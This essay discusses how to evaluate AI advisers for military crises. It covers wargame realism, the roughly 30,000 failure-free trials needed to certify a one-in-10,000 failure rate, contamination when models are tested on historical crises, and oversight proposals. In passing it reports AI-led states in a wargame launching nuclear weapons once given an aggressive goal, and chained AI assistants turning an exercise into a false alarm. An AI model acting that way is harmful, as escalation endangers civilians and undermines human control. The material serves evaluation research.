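The US Air Force has compared people with AI tools on planning problems, such as how a bomber should approach a target. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the DASH 3 trial, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made in about 19 minutes. These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best tool with typical people. In an earlier trial, DASH 2, the software was about as accurate as people but generated 30 times as many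 options, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to keep checking that the plans were viable. None of these figures measures whether carrying out a viable plan would widen a war.

### What a wargame can and cannot show

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that people behave more realistically in wargames than in other kinds of study. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, sets out their reasons: games absorb the players, expert players resemble real decision-makers, and players respond to one another and face the consequences of their choices. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for realism, not prediction. Tecott replies that a well-designed game, repeated many times, should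 help researchers predict what usually happens, even if it can't predict a particular crisis.

She also points out that no game can make players feel that millions of people may die. The results may depend on the game's opening story, and Americans may play China badly. The adjudicators, who decide what each move achieves, sometimes push a game towards the lesson they want to teach. League and Dawson add that games make players more inclined to act than they would be in reality, and that most wargames presented as analytic lack proper statistics and control groups.

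Random assignment partly addresses the problem of an artificial setting. If the setting makes every team too aggressive, comparing teams with and without AI may still give a roughly correct result. The comparison would mislead if the setting changed how people use the AI's advice. A player with nothing at stake may accept a recommendation that a frightened president would reject, or the other way round. The experiment is therefore better at showing the direction of an effect than its size, and a 10% rate of severe escalation in the game would not mean a 10% rate in real crises.

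Replacing the experts with language models would make the games much cheaper, but Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data on the models, not on people. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions could capture how strange people are. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues define wargames as requiring human players, so Payne's 21 games would not qualify.

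Games between models can still help researchers design the more expensive games with human teams. In League and Dawson's wargame, the two AI-led nuclear states avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told that state to resolve its border dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched. Each version had only a few runs. League and Dawson propose running one fixed model a few hundred times, varying whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a menu of actions. If the goal explains most of the difference in outcomes, researchers would have to give human teams with and without AI exactly the same instructions about winning.

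### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Even 800 games would be too few to show that an AI adviser meets Gooen's standard of 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000. *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* sets that standard for honesty, not crisis decisions, and doesn't specify whether the rate is per decision or per year. If it is per decision, a government that made 100 sensitive decisions a day would still have a failure about every 100 days.

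If each trial independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

**(1 − 0.0001)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 29,956**

The test would require about 30,000 trials without a single failure, or about 47,000 if it allowed one. An adviser that fails once in 20,000 trials on average is twice as safe as the standard requires, but it would have only a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-trial test.

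In the nuclear benchmark, Claude gave 29,580 answers on escalation without ever recommending nuclear use. That record would be almost good enough if the answers were independent, but they came from only 76 scenarios, with about 390 answers to each. Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers to the same scenario are correlated. Counted as 76 trials, the record rules out only failure rates above about 4%. If Claude has a flaw that appears only when an early-warning satellite fails, more answers about crises with working satellites will never reveal it. Repeated runs of one model can give a precise but wrong result, which League and Dawson compare to weighing a steak over and over on a faulty scale.

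Writing 30,000 scenarios would not fully solve the problem. If the same two specialists wrote them all, they would leave out crises that neither had imagined. Random trials also measure how often a system fails, but an adversary would search for the one brief in 10,000 that makes it fail.

Real crises are far too rare to provide enough cases. The International Crisis Behavior project, a standard academic dataset, lists roughly 500 international crises since 1918. A government that faced one serious crisis a month would need 2,500 years to collect 30,000 cases.

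Gooen's double authorisation could reduce the number of trials needed. About 300 trials without a failure would show that the official approves fewer than 1 in 100 bad requests, and another 300 would show the same for the AI. Auditors would still have to check that the two fail independently, for example by giving the AI several hundred past corruption cases that officials missed.

### Replaying crises that are already over

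Test designers can get realistic detail with little work by using historical crises. For the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, the writer asked Claude for a memo to the president based only on public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. But telling a model to ignore later events does not remove them from its training. For example, a model that recommends a blockade when tested on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis may just be repeating what Kennedy did.

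In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They suggest starting from the exact historical record and changing more and more of it to find when a model stops repeating history. If the advice stays the same after the changes have made it absurd, a good score on the original crisis means very little.

A cleaner method is to test the model only on events that happened after its training ended, and to block it from searching for later news. Testers still couldn't score advice that the government didn't follow, but they could grade factual estimates. In October 1962, for example, American intelligence estimated that there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were more than 40,000. The correct figure is now in published histories of the crisis, so a model may already know it, but governments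 could use secret files on later crises that no model has read.

A ministry could also have an AI adviser make forecasts during real crises, seal them until each crisis ends, and then compare them with what happened. This would rule out hindsight, but it would not show how leaders would have used the advice.

### Learning from real use

On 9 November 1979, a recorded missile-attack exercise scenario mistakenly went beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and American fighters took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. Near misses like this are more common than disasters, so organisations can learn from them sooner.

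Eurasia Review describes how AI could cause a similar error. One AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, another puts the summary into a staff briefing, and a third proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees what look like three reports that confirm one another. Militaries can test for this by planting a false report and checking whether it gets through.

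Counts of reported incidents are harder to interpret. Investigators also need to know how often officials use the system, because ten errors in a million consultations are far less alarming than ten in 100. Officials report only the errors they notice, and those who trust a system most are likely to notice the fewest. A rise in reports may mean that staff are checking more carefully. Planted errors help here too, because investigators know how many there were to find.

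Publishing incidents would help outsiders judge the dispute, but it could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that leaders who discover during a crisis that someone has compromised their AI might escalate deliberately, because they no longer know which of their forces they can rely on. Sharing incident reports confidentially among allies might be a reasonable middle ground.

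### What governments and testers ask for

Rules for AI weapons are stricter than rules for AI that gives advice. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use, but software that only advises a commander generally falls outside it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises traceability and governability, which are general principles rather than standards a system can pass or fail.

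The most specific proposals come from researchers. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that:

- commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances their staff may use a decision-support system
- operators train on its limits, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- units that use it go through regular certification
- each unit has a responsible AI officer, who reports errors and harms in the way that safety officers already report accidents

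CSET also separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A system that correctly calculates how far a missile can fly may still fail to predict whether an enemy will fire one. A certificate should therefore name both the software and the task it is certified for. None of these recommendations binds a government or sets a maximum failure rate.

Jensen and colleagues recommend testing models by repeating each question, shuffling the options, varying the countries, testing related subjects separately and checking whether the options leave out answers a model would give. These steps are easy enough to repeat whenever a supplier updates a model, but they do not test the people who will use it. An earlier CSET report, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they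 will rely on. Repeating those tests is much slower, because ministers and generals would have to find time for them after every major update.
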